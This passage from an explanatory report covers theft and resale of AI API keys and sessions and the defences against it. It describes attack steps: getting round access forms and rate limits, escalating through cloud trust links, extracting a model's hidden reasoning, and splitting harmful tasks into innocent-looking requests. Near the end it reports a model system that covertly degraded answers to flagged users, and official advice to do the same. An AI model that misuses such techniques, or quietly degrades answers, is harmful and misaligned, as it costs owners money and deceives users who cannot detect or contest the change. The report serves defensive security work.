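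A monthly cap limits how much a thief can spend but not how quickly. If the email firm capped its monthly spending at $36,000, the Jet Night thief could use all of it within 18 minutes on the first day. The firm's summaries would then stop until the next month or until somebody raised the limit. When Sysdig first described LLMjacking, it warned that a thief who uses up a quota also locks out its owner, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*. The outage would, however, alert the firm to a problem long before the invoice arrived.

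Rate caps stop a fast thief sooner, but not instantly. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack in which the thief held a long-lived key to a cloud account. CrowdStrike does not name the cloud, but the commands it lists belong to AWS. The thief first ran the command that checks whose key it is, which the intruders in Entro's experiment avoided. The thief then ran test commands to see what the key allowed, and tried to call a model. The call failed, partly because no one had filled in a form describing the account's intended use of the models.

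The thief solved this by using the key to create a temporary session with the same permissions as the compromised user, and named it to look like an ordinary login. CrowdStrike thinks the thief then opened the cloud's administration website. The thief submitted the missing form from within that session. Nearly 200,000 calls followed in two minutes, until the cloud began to refuse requests above the permitted rate. CrowdStrike logged only a few after that.

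At $2 a call, 200,000 calls would cost $400,000, but the true charge was probably much lower because some calls returned errors and others were tiny tests to see whether the service was up. Shivam notes in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike gives no final bill. The case still shows why the rate allowance matters, because a limit that takes two minutes to act lets through several weeks' worth of calls on an account that normally makes a few thousand a day.

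The form failed as a barrier because the stolen identity had permission to fill it in. Google and Mandiant saw the same problem in several cases, where the victim's AI services were off at the time of the break-in and the intruders turned them on. A company with a cloud account can therefore receive a large bill for a language model even if it has never used one.

Intruders with enough permissions can raise the other limits too. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's account of a thief who signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements, chose the most expensive models, and evaded rate limits by continually creating and deleting service accounts (accounts for programs rather than people). A group that Google calls UNC6993 generated extra API keys, enabled the services they needed, and quickly ran up more than $100,000. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約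 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* recounts an earlier case in which an intruder used Google's own quota service to request more graphics processors for the victim's account.

A cap gives little protection if a thief can easily get the login needed to change it. A limit on each account also does little if a stolen key can create new accounts with their own allowances. Anthropic's default limits cover the whole organisation, so extra keys do not raise the total. A cloud customer can get a similar effect by letting only a few well-protected administrators change quotas, billing and AI services. Google's researchers recommend treating any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a serious security incident, but this depends on detecting the activation, and charges may have started by then.

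### Narrower keys

The email firm's calls cost about four cents each and the thief's cost $2, so a limit on the number of calls lets the thief spend nearly 50 times as much as the firm would at the same rate. The firm can close most of this gap with a key that works only with the cheap model it uses and a limit counted in text tokens. If those measures held the thief to about four cents a call, 2,000 calls an hour would cost about $83, and eight hours would cost $667 instead of $32,000. The Google researchers recommend separate keys for each model and environment, so that the key to a simple tool can't be used for the most expensive models.

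Separate keys also limit the damage from revocation. If one key serves ten programs, revoking it stops all ten, so the firm may hesitate. If each program has its own key, the firm can revoke one and keep the other nine programs running. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, creates a key for each user. Anthropic limits Claude Code's rate of use separately from the customer's other work, lets administrators set a monthly spend limit for each user, and disables a user's key when they leave the organisation. An ordinary workspace key keeps working after the person who made it leaves.

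Keys with narrow permissions take work to maintain, and firms tend to be most careless where they think the stakes are low. Blackpanda, an incident-response firm, described in August 2026 how a thief used a single live login session to gain administrator rights at a Singapore logistics group. The thief could not get those rights in the group's production systems but did get them in its development environment. The credential had been on a criminal marketplace for a month without the group's knowledge.

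Storing keys more safely does not reduce their permissions. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a vault made by the team's own company, Corvic AI. An AI agent names the service it needs, and the vault adds the credential outside the agent's view and only for that service's address. All 16 checks came out as predicted, and the agent never saw a credential. But the vault passes on whatever permissions the key has. On the team's own 25-point risk scale, which relies on judgement rather than measurement, the vault cut the risk from a replayed long-lived credential from 20 to 8, and the risk from one with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

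### Network allowlists

With an allowlist, the provider accepts a key only from certain network addresses, such as those of the email firm's servers. A thief who copies the key to a rented server can't use it there. In the formula, *r* falls to zero for everyone outside the list. Google Cloud sells a version called VPC Service Controls, which blocks calls from outside a boundary around a customer's projects. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) recommends it as a defense against stolen credentials, but a customer has to set it up.

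Allowlists suit a program that runs in one place, but not a travelling employee whose address changes from hotel to hotel. They also don't help if the thief works from inside the permitted network, as the intruder who requested extra graphics processors did. That intruder entered the victim's Google Cloud account with a leaked GitHub credential, installed relay software there, opened it to the internet and changed the firewall to let outsiders connect. Requests from a relay in the victim's own cloud can come from the victim's own addresses, so an allowlist that trusted those addresses would let the relay's customers in.

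### Revoking keys found in public code

Some providers search public code for leaked keys and disable the ones they find, so the owner doesn't have to notice the leak first. Kenney and colleagues cite GitGuardian, a company that sells leak detection, which counted 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2024. That count covers secrets of every kind, and GitGuardian did not confirm that each one worked.

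Google Cloud automatically disables an exposed service account key unless the customer has chosen another setting. This is one of the few protections customers get without asking. It applies to service account keys, so it may not cover the plain API keys that many developers use for Gemini, Google's family of models.

Revocation shortens *t*, and a difference of minutes changes how much it helps. Thieves first tried Entro's exposed keys after 17 minutes on average. If a provider had found and disabled each key within ten minutes, most of those thieves would have been too late. If the provider disabled a key ten minutes after the thief first used it, a thief spending at Jet Night's rate would already have cost the owner about $21,000. An intruder who has used the first key to create others still has access after the first is revoked. One intruder in the Google and Mandiant cases made a back-up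 account and disguised it as a tool for saving money on cloud bills.

Scanners also find only keys that have been exposed publicly, so they miss those that an infostealer took from a laptop or that a supplier lost. Somebody has to report those thefts. Jet Night announced several outages on Telegram, which Google's researchers attributed to victims discovering the break-ins and revoking their keys. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, adds that some sellers now offer "guaranteed access" and replace a blocked account free of charge. Revoking a key therefore stops one owner's loss, but the buyer moves on to another owner's account.

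### Credentials that expire

Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS all publish guidance on time-limited keys, according to IT Brew. Customers have to adopt it themselves, and the key in CrowdStrike's May 2026 case was long-lived.

A program that uses short-lived credentials usually keeps a longer-lived secret on its machine to renew them. Workload identity federation removes the need for that secret, so the firm has no long-lived cloud key to leak. The platform that runs the program, such as GitHub's service for building software, issues a signed statement that identifies the job. The cloud provider's system, which is configured in advance to trust such statements from particular jobs, checks the signature and returns a credential that soon expires.

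The weak point is the agreement to trust the platform, and a group that Google calls UNC6426 exploited such an agreement in August 2025. The attack began when someone planted password-stealing code in Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. When an employee of the victim opened a code editor that used Nx, the planted code stole the employee's GitHub credential. Two days later, UNC6426 was exploring the victim's GitHub account with a program that extracts secrets from automated build systems, and the group found a service account's credentials there.

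UNC6426 then used that service account to request temporary AWS credentials through the connection between GitHub and AWS. AWS granted them because the victim had configured it to trust requests made through that connection. The job's role had permission to create other roles, so the group used it to create one with full administrator rights. Gaining those rights took less than 72 hours. UNC6426 read stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and published the victim's private code before the victim removed the group's access, three days after the first theft.

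The code planted in Nx tried to search for files with an AI tool on the employee's machine, but Google Cloud reports no use of AI services in the victim's cloud account, though an administrator could have called or enabled them. The temporary credentials presumably expired on schedule, but this didn't matter because the thief could request more. In the formula, *t* is the time until the thief loses the means of getting credentials, which can be much longer than any one credential lasts. The victim would have lost far less if the build job had lacked permission to create roles. Techzine reports that, in another case, malware abused the same arrangement by stealing GitHub's signed identity statements and using them to publish software packages with valid certificates of origin.

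Temporary credentials can also outlast the key that produced them. The thief in CrowdStrike's case used a long-lived key to create a temporary session, which AWS normally honours until it expires, even if the owner has since deactivated the key. An owner who deactivates only the key may wrongly think that the theft is over. To stop it, the owner must also remove the permissions of the user the key belongs to.

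### Credentials that a copy cannot use

With all the controls so far, a copied credential still works for a while. Binding stops it from working on its own, because the server also requires proof that the sender holds a private key that is never sent with the request.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) extends OAuth so that a program must prove it holds a private key tied to its access credential. The program generates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the credential. With every request, the program sends a new signature covering the address, the type of request and the time. The API server checks that the signature is valid and that the public key matches the fingerprint. Somebody who copies only the credential can't produce the signature.

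Mutual TLS checks the program's identity as part of the encrypted connection. On an ordinary secure connection, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the program also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key, and the server accepts the credential only from that certificate's holder. The firm must issue, store and renew a certificate for every machine, and any intermediary that decrypts the traffic must pass the proof along correctly. Device-bound session credentials offer similar protection for people who log in through a browser. The website issues short-lived cookies and renews them only when the browser signs a challenge with a key tied to the device.

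According to the Google and Mandiant report, UNC6993 ran a fake portal for joining a group of language-model users, where visitors pasted in data that contained a live session credential. If the credential had been bound to the visitor's device, UNC6993 could not have renewed it or used it elsewhere.

OpenAI took a related but weaker step in April 2026. According to IT Brew, it required members of Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security specialists OpenAI's most permissive models, to log in with passkeys or physical security keys. Passkeys stop a thief from harvesting a password on a fake login page, but they don't protect the session after login unless the website also binds it to the device.

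Binding a credential to a private key does not stop malware that stays on the owner's machine, because the malware can send requests from there and have the machine sign them. If the key sits in an ordinary file, an infostealer can copy it along with the credential, so binding works best when the key is stored in special hardware that does not release it. Binding also doesn't help when the thief has broken into a supplier that legitimately holds both the credential and the key. But a thief who can't copy the key has to stay connected to the victim's or supplier's computers, where security software might detect the intrusion.

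### Who pays

A provider bills stolen calls as ordinary use because they arrive with a valid credential. AWS's standard customer agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, authorised or not, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that Google thinks of cloud security as "shared fate". The provider protects the data centres, and the customer has to look after its logins.

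Providers sometimes forgive the bill, as AWS did for the man who woke to a $730 charge that kept growing, but customers can't count on it. Google, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, reported charges above $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access. These figures probably overstate the usual loss, because they come from cases where someone called in Mandiant.

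This arrangement gives the customer the strongest reason to set limits, but limits can also stop legitimate work. If the email firm's daily spending varies by $150 around an average of $1,000, a hard cap of $1,450 would stop its summaries by chance about once in two years, and a cap of $1,300 about every six weeks. A busy season would trigger either one far more often. The owner notices every false stop, while a theft may never happen, so the firm can easily persuade itself to set a cap far above its normal spending. Even a cap of $5,000 a day, though, would have cut the Jet Night victim's loss by more than 99%.

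The provider's incentives are mixed. When the customer pays for stolen calls, the provider collects full price, and a default that interrupts paying customers loses it revenue and goodwill. When the provider forgives the bill, it bears the computing cost, and a cloud platform may still owe the company that made the model. Providers also lose customers who receive a shocking invoice, and stolen access supplies relays that undercut their prices. SecurityBrief reports that Google has itself disabled accounts and other assets behind several of the campaigns it had observed. Still, a provider that doesn't have to absorb the loss has less reason to make low caps, short-lived keys or credential binding the default.

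A supplier entrusted with a customer's key may have the least incentive to protect it, because the customer pays for any stolen usage unless their contract says otherwise. The customer can limit the loss by giving each supplier a separate key with a low usage cap. Separate keys also let the customer identify which supplier leaked.

Caps also reduce what thieves can earn. Collier said that personal AI accounts fetch little on criminal forums while company accounts sell, and that specialists in breaking into company clouds now work with the people running the relays. Company accounts usually have higher caps, though buyers may also want the company data behind them. A key capped at $5,000 a day is worth less to a relay than one capped at $1 million, so wide use of low caps would make the trade less profitable even for thieves who are never caught.

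### Harm that costs little

John Hultquist, chief analyst of the same Google group, argues in World Journal's *Google威脅情報小組警示：LLM劫持正興起* that cutting off stolen access protects the owner's budget and also shields everyone else from large numbers of cheap, automated attacks. That is plausible for attackers who need volume. Using a model to probe thousands of companies at once takes a great many text tokens, so caps on stolen keys would slow such attackers down or force them to steal more keys.

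Someone attacking a single target needs far fewer calls. Under the tight cap of $1,450, the email firm leaves $450 unused on an average day. That is enough for 225 calls at the $2 per call that Jet Night's supplier ran up, or more than 10,000 at the firm's own four cents. An intruder could use those calls to write a program that steals passwords, search a stolen database for people to blackmail, and draft the blackmail letters. The firm cannot lower the cap much further without stopping its own summaries, and the people who receive the letters cannot set a cap because they have no account with the provider.

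## What can a provider see across accounts that a customer cannot?

A thief who spends $182 a day on a firm's account can stay below every limit the firm has set. The provider receives requests from all its customers, so if a relay holds the keys of 55 unrelated firms, the provider can notice that all 55 keys are sending requests from one server. Source-based detection checks whether a credential's rightful owner is using it. It relies mostly on the circumstances of a request, such as where and when it was sent, and less on its content.

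### What arrives with a request

Each request comes from a network address, which points to a country and usually to a particular internet company or hosting firm. The request normally includes the name and version number of the program that sent it. The provider records the time, the model and the number of text tokens. It also knows when the customer opened the account, the email address they used and the card they pay with.

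A provider can compare all of this with the account's own history. Suppose the firm that summarises its customers' emails has always sent its requests from two servers in one city. Then its key starts sending requests from a rented server abroad, through a different program, to a model the firm has never used. The provider has good reason to suspect a theft, although the firm might have changed hosting companies or hired a contractor. An account that a fraudster opened last week has no such history, so the provider has to compare it with other accounts.

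NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) lists signs of distillation, most of which would also fit a relay. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists subscriptions that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once, groups of accounts that behave in step, and sudden changes in identifying details. Some of these signs mean little for an API key. Constant use is suspicious on a personal subscription because people sleep, but the email firm's software may well run overnight.

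### Linking accounts

When one of the 55 firms reports a theft, the provider can look up where the unexplained requests came from. If it finds the other 54 firms' keys in use at the same address, it can warn those firms, which have noticed nothing. The provider may not need the first complaint, because the small increases on 55 bills add up to $10,000 a day from one server.

A shared IP address is weak evidence by itself that accounts have the same operator, because universities, company networks and commercial gateways put many honest customers behind one address. The provider therefore looks for accounts that share several traits and gives more weight to rarer ones. Thousands of customers use the same popular coding program, but forty accounts in forty names that pay with one card probably belong to one operator.

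Anthropic describes an account from its investigation of research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The account was registered with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. Its logins came through proxies, servers that pass on other people's traffic, which were also used by a farm of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The account turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had used it for about an hour to draft a grant application.

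Similar prompts can link accounts too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) quotes a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any analyst might write that, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

### The stolen sessions of August 2026

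*Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) quotes an email that Anthropic sent to some Claude users in late August 2026 to explain why it had logged them out. Anthropic blamed common infostealers, five on Windows and one on a small number of Macs, that had copied the users' session credentials and saved passwords. It cancelled the sessions, removed the saved payment methods and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised.

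Before that, users had little evidence of the theft. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* reports that the email told them theft was the likely cause if their usage limits had "refilled and then drained" while they were not using Claude. A user could easily have mistaken that for a fault in the meter. One victim traced the infection to a pirated game, and Notebookcheck reports that Windows' built-in antivirus program, Windows Defender, did not react to it. According to Paubox (2026), Anthropic detected the suspicious activity itself, and the public learned of it when users posted the emails.

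Anthropic has not disclosed how many accounts the thief took over, what the thief did with them, how long the thief had access before Anthropic acted, or how many people Anthropic logged out by mistake. The case is good evidence that a provider can notice a theft its customers missed, but it does not show how often this happens.

Anthropic told users to remove malware from their computers before anything else, because malware that remains can steal the next session too. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also warned it might log users out again if it saw more misuse. It can repeat this step because an honest user who is logged out by mistake only has to log in and re-enter a card number. Revoking an API key by mistake would halt a customer's software, so a provider needs stronger evidence to revoke a key than to end a session.

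### The distillation campaigns

The most detailed public evidence on linking accounts comes from campaigns to train rival models on Claude's answers. Anthropic says the relays that serve these campaigns often use stolen API keys, along with accounts opened with false identities and stolen cards.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, counting one request and its answer as an exchange. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

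Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through their synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and traced them to particular researchers at the company through request metadata. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used hundreds of accounts of different kinds, but details in its requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

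In September 2026 Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Alibaba's was by far the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The table shows the average number of exchanges per account, calculated from that disclosure. The first row uses figures from a letter of 10 June to two American senators, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

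| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | one day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, passing on its own customers' requests | ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

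A programmer using a coding assistant can easily send several hundred requests in a day, so most of these accounts would look idle by comparison. The averages understate what a working account sent, because operators constantly open and abandon accounts. Still, a provider that checked each account separately for heavy use would probably have missed Moonshot's and Xiaomi's accounts entirely.

Google describes a similar campaign against its own model in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). It counts more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, and says its systems recognised the attack in real time. Google attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world.

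These counts come from the accusers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the September findings as allegations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic accused in September. He calls the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and points out that the whole industry uses distillation. Neither point is relevant to whether the accounts were fraudulent. Alibaba did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. The American agencies also name DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, but they presumably drew partly on what the AI companies told them.

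The number of campaigns that went unnoticed is unknown. The campaigns Anthropic found were large, and a relay with a few dozen stolen keys leaves far fewer connections to find.

### Naming the organisation before acting

Banning a single fraudulent account achieves little because the operator opens another. One relay network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a spare pool it had ready.

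Anthropic tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts and then act against everything that organisation uses. If it succeeds, the organisation loses its spare accounts along with the active ones. Investigators who know how the organisation works can also recognise it when it comes back.

A shared address or payment card identifies the relay, which may have many customers. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To tell the laboratories apart, Anthropic needs evidence from the requests themselves, such as their prompts or the details that led it to DeepSeek's researchers. The provider also has to identify accounts that belong to victims of stolen keys. It should revoke those keys and tell the owners instead of banning the accounts.

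Attribution also takes time, and the figures for Alibaba suggest how much traffic can get through meanwhile. Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges by 5 June and 151 million by the end of July. If the June count was complete, Alibaba sent at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after Anthropic had identified the campaign, or about 2.2 million a day, nearly three-quarters of its peak rate. Alternatively, Anthropic may have discovered later that much of the earlier traffic was also Alibaba's. Either way, Anthropic's linking of traffic to Alibaba was slow or incomplete for much of the summer.

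Such a delay is worse for the owner of a stolen key, who pays for every day of it. The provider also has less to gain from waiting when keys are stolen, because it can warn each owner as soon as it finds their key and keep investigating the relay.

Each provider, much like each of the 55 firms, sees only part of the activity. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies spread their work over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single company sees all of it. The agencies want providers to compare what they see, and Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation. In its letter, Anthropic asked Congress to make such sharing easier because it believes antitrust rules hinder it.

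### Stricter rules for new accounts

Some of Anthropic's changes apply to whole classes of accounts, whether or not anyone suspects them. In February it tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. It can also require proof of identity for accounts that show signs of resale.

The reasoning that Claude produces before it answers is especially valuable to anyone training a rival model. In a long conversation, the developer's program sends the earlier messages back to Anthropic with each new request, along with the reasoning in encrypted form. Distillers found that they could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by altering the messages or instructions that came before it. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a rule called preserved thinking, which stops API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 from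 making such changes. For older accounts, the API records such changes but acts on them only if the developer has asked it to.

The rule inconveniences some honest developers. A program might insert a reminder into an earlier message and remove it before the next request, which makes the later reasoning invalid under the rule. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses and describes other ways to achieve the same results. Anthropic exempted older accounts, which avoided breaking software that customers already ran.

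Account age is a reasonable sign of fraud when relays register accounts in bulk, but it doesn't help detect a stolen key, which may belong to a long-standing customer. Anthropic applies the rule to every API account on its newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

### A detector that needs no examples of attacks

Linking accounts depends on clues that their operator may change. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look instead for a shift in what customers as a group are asking. Their detector needs only past queries from honest users, so a provider can use it without knowing what the next campaign will look like.

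It works on a window of 1,500 incoming queries. A small language model converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares the window with a sample of 1,500 honest queries, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

Here *A* is the average similarity between pairs of queries in the window, *B* is the same average for the honest sample, and *C* is the average similarity between a query from the window and one from the sample. Similarity is close to 1 when two queries mean nearly the same thing and falls towards 0 as their meanings diverge. If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are almost equal and the result is close to zero. If the window holds hundreds of variations on a few themes that honest users rarely raise, *C* is lower than *A* and *B*,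 and the result rises.

Liu and colleagues compared honest batches with one another 1,000 times and set the alarm threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceeded. This suggests a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the measured rate was 5.3% when they compared each window with a single honest sample. The rate fell to 0.3% when they averaged over 20 samples, which evens out chance differences.

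The detector was tested on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries came from four published methods of copying a model, and the normal ones from public collections such as film reviews, news stories and chatbot conversations. The detector caught every window in which attack queries made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the total. It caught 93.7% of windows when the share was 10%, and 59% when it was 5%.

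The detector works much better on larger windows of queries. In a test on five of the pairings, it detected a 10% share in only 4.8% of windows of 100 queries, compared with 93.6% of windows of 1,500. An account that sends six requests a day, like the average one in Moonshot's network, would take 250 days to fill a window of 1,500. All 5,380 accounts together would fill one in about 72 minutes. The detector is therefore much more useful to a provider that has already linked the accounts.

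The method's weakest point is the honest sample. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of it with attack queries, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%, because clean traffic now looked odd. A provider whose past traffic contains an undiscovered campaign could have the same problem. An attacker can also choose queries that resemble ordinary ones. In one test, this lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70% when attack queries made up 5% of traffic, but it also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

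A real provider's false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 0.3%. Liu and colleagues measured that rate on honest queries from the same collections that supplied the honest sample, but real customers' queries change over time. A hospital that started to summarise thousands of patient records in one week would shift the mix of queries much as an attacker does. Liu and colleagues warn that a fixed sample goes out of date, and they recommend regular recalibration, as well as human review before a provider acts against anyone.

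### Why most alerts would be wrong

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a provider has one million active API keys and thieves are using 1,000 of them. Its detector catches 90% of the stolen keys and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 900 stolen keys and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of its 10,890 alerts are right. If the provider revoked every flagged key, it would cut off about 11 honest customers for each thief. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each alert instead, reviewing them all would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work.

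No provider has published how many keys are stolen, so the number here is an assumption. If 10,000 of the million keys were stolen, about 48% of the alerts would be right, but if only 100 were, fewer than 1% would be.

A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If it has the same error rates and the provider acts only when both checks flag a key, they catch 810 of the stolen keys and wrongly flag about 100 honest ones, so 89% of the alerts are right. The provider misses 90 stolen keys that one check would have caught.

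Independence means that an honest customer who trips the first check is no more likely than other honest customers to trip the second. The signals providers use probably aren't independent. When the email firm moves its software to a new hosting company, its network address changes. Its developers may update the program at the same time, and the requests may start to arrive at different hours, so one innocent event can set off three signals. The table shows how quickly the benefit of the second check disappears, assuming it still catches 90% of the stolen keys that the first one flagged.

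| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second check repeats | Honest keys that both checks flag | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 89% |
| 10% | 999 | 45% |
| 30% | 2,997 | 21% |
| 50% | 4,995 | 14% |

To improve on this, a provider needs a different kind of evidence, such as the key appearing in public code or the customer stating that it did not send the requests.

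Linking also lets the provider apply the detector to a group of keys that are more likely to be stolen. Suppose 1,000 keys send requests from one hosting company's servers, and the provider knows from earlier cases that about 100 of them are stolen. The original detector, applied only to these keys, flags 90 stolen ones and nine honest ones, so 91% of its alerts are right. The detector is no better than before, but a tenth of the keys it checks are stolen instead of a thousandth. The calculation holds only if the detector ignores the hosting company, because the provider has already used that clue to choose the keys.

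### Acting on a suspicion

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the provider does next. A warning email takes the customer a few minutes to deal with. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic's system could degrade or alter answers without telling the user if it flagged them for suspected distillation of the model, according to WinBuzzer (2026). AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it withdrew the hidden limits within days (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and said it would send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell users each time.

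Three months later the American agencies recommended much the same hidden measures. They advise providers that suspect malicious distillation to alter their answers subtly, and Help Net Security adds that providers can move suspects to weaker models without telling them. The agencies' reasoning makes sense, because a distiller who knows which accounts have been caught can switch to others, as Alibaba did.

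The hidden measures also conceal the provider's mistakes. If the detector in the example triggered them, 9,990 honest customers would get worse answers, and most would never find out why. If the provider openly refuses a request, the customer can complain, which shows the provider that its detector was wrong. But a customer who gets a slightly worse answer will probably blame the model, and the provider will keep believing that its detector makes few errors.

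## Can harmful use be stopped without knowing whose key it is?

With a use-based safeguard, a provider can assess a request by its content alone, even if it can't tell a thief from the key's owner. For example, it can refuse a request for a program that steals passwords, whether the request comes from a stolen key, a trial account created in bulk or a paying customer's account.

The argument for relying on such safeguards has three premises:

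1. The harmful requests pass through the provider.
2. The harm shows in the requests and answers, or in a pattern across them.
3. The provider runs the check on every key.

If all three hold, the provider can stop the harm without finding out who holds the key. It can also refuse a single request without revoking the key, so the firm that summarises its customers' emails would still get its summaries while the thief was refused.

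The argument covers only harm done with the model's answers. A student who does homework on a stolen key asks for nothing dangerous, so a use-based safeguard won't stop the student from running up the owner's bill. Such use may be common, since most of the stolen-key prompts that Sysdig read were role-play. Spending caps and source-based detection are needed to limit it.

### Checking each request and answer

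The simplest use-based safeguard is a classifier, a model trained to label text as allowed or forbidden. Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so a provider can screen messages with a lighter one first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a system for Claude. The lighter classifier scores each new message in the context of the conversation so far. If the score is suspicious, a stronger classifier decides whether to refuse.

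The system ran on Claude's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in "shadow" mode, recording its decisions without acting on them. The lightweight detector passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It increased computation by about 3.5%. Testers also looked for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets forbidden answers to any question. They found none that produced all eight target answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

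The refusal rate counts every refusal, right or wrong, so mistaken refusals affected at most one request in 2,000. At that rate the email firm, which sends 24,000 requests a day, would lose 12 summaries a day. It would probably lose fewer, because emails about late parcels don't look much like requests for weapons.

None of these steps uses the key, and one of Anthropic's cases suggests that such safeguards work on fraudulent accounts. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning. It then tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, which has stricter safeguards against hacking than Anthropic's older models. The safeguards degraded the results until Zhipu gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Anthropic is reporting the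 success of its own product, but it also concedes that its older model was easier to exploit.

Similarly, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the weakest. Anthropic estimates that those models gave mostly clerical help. The provider therefore has to check every key on every model capable of doing the harm.

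Harmful requests may also never reach the provider. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell access. The platform's developers had built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. They later added a test that failed if any such prompt reached Claude.

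### Reviewing a whole conversation

Someone who wants a phishing kit can ask separately for a login page, a polite email about a password reset, and help putting a link in the email. Researchers call this a decomposition attack, because the attacker breaks a harmful task into requests that each look innocent.

A sequential monitor is meant to catch harmful tasks that are split across several requests. It re-evaluates the whole conversation each time a new message arrives, so that the requests are judged together. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups, including sequential ones. They used 582 harmful tasks that other researchers had split into three to thirteen requests each, and 583 harmless tasks for comparison. A language model turned the tasks into full conversations by playing both the assistant and its tools.

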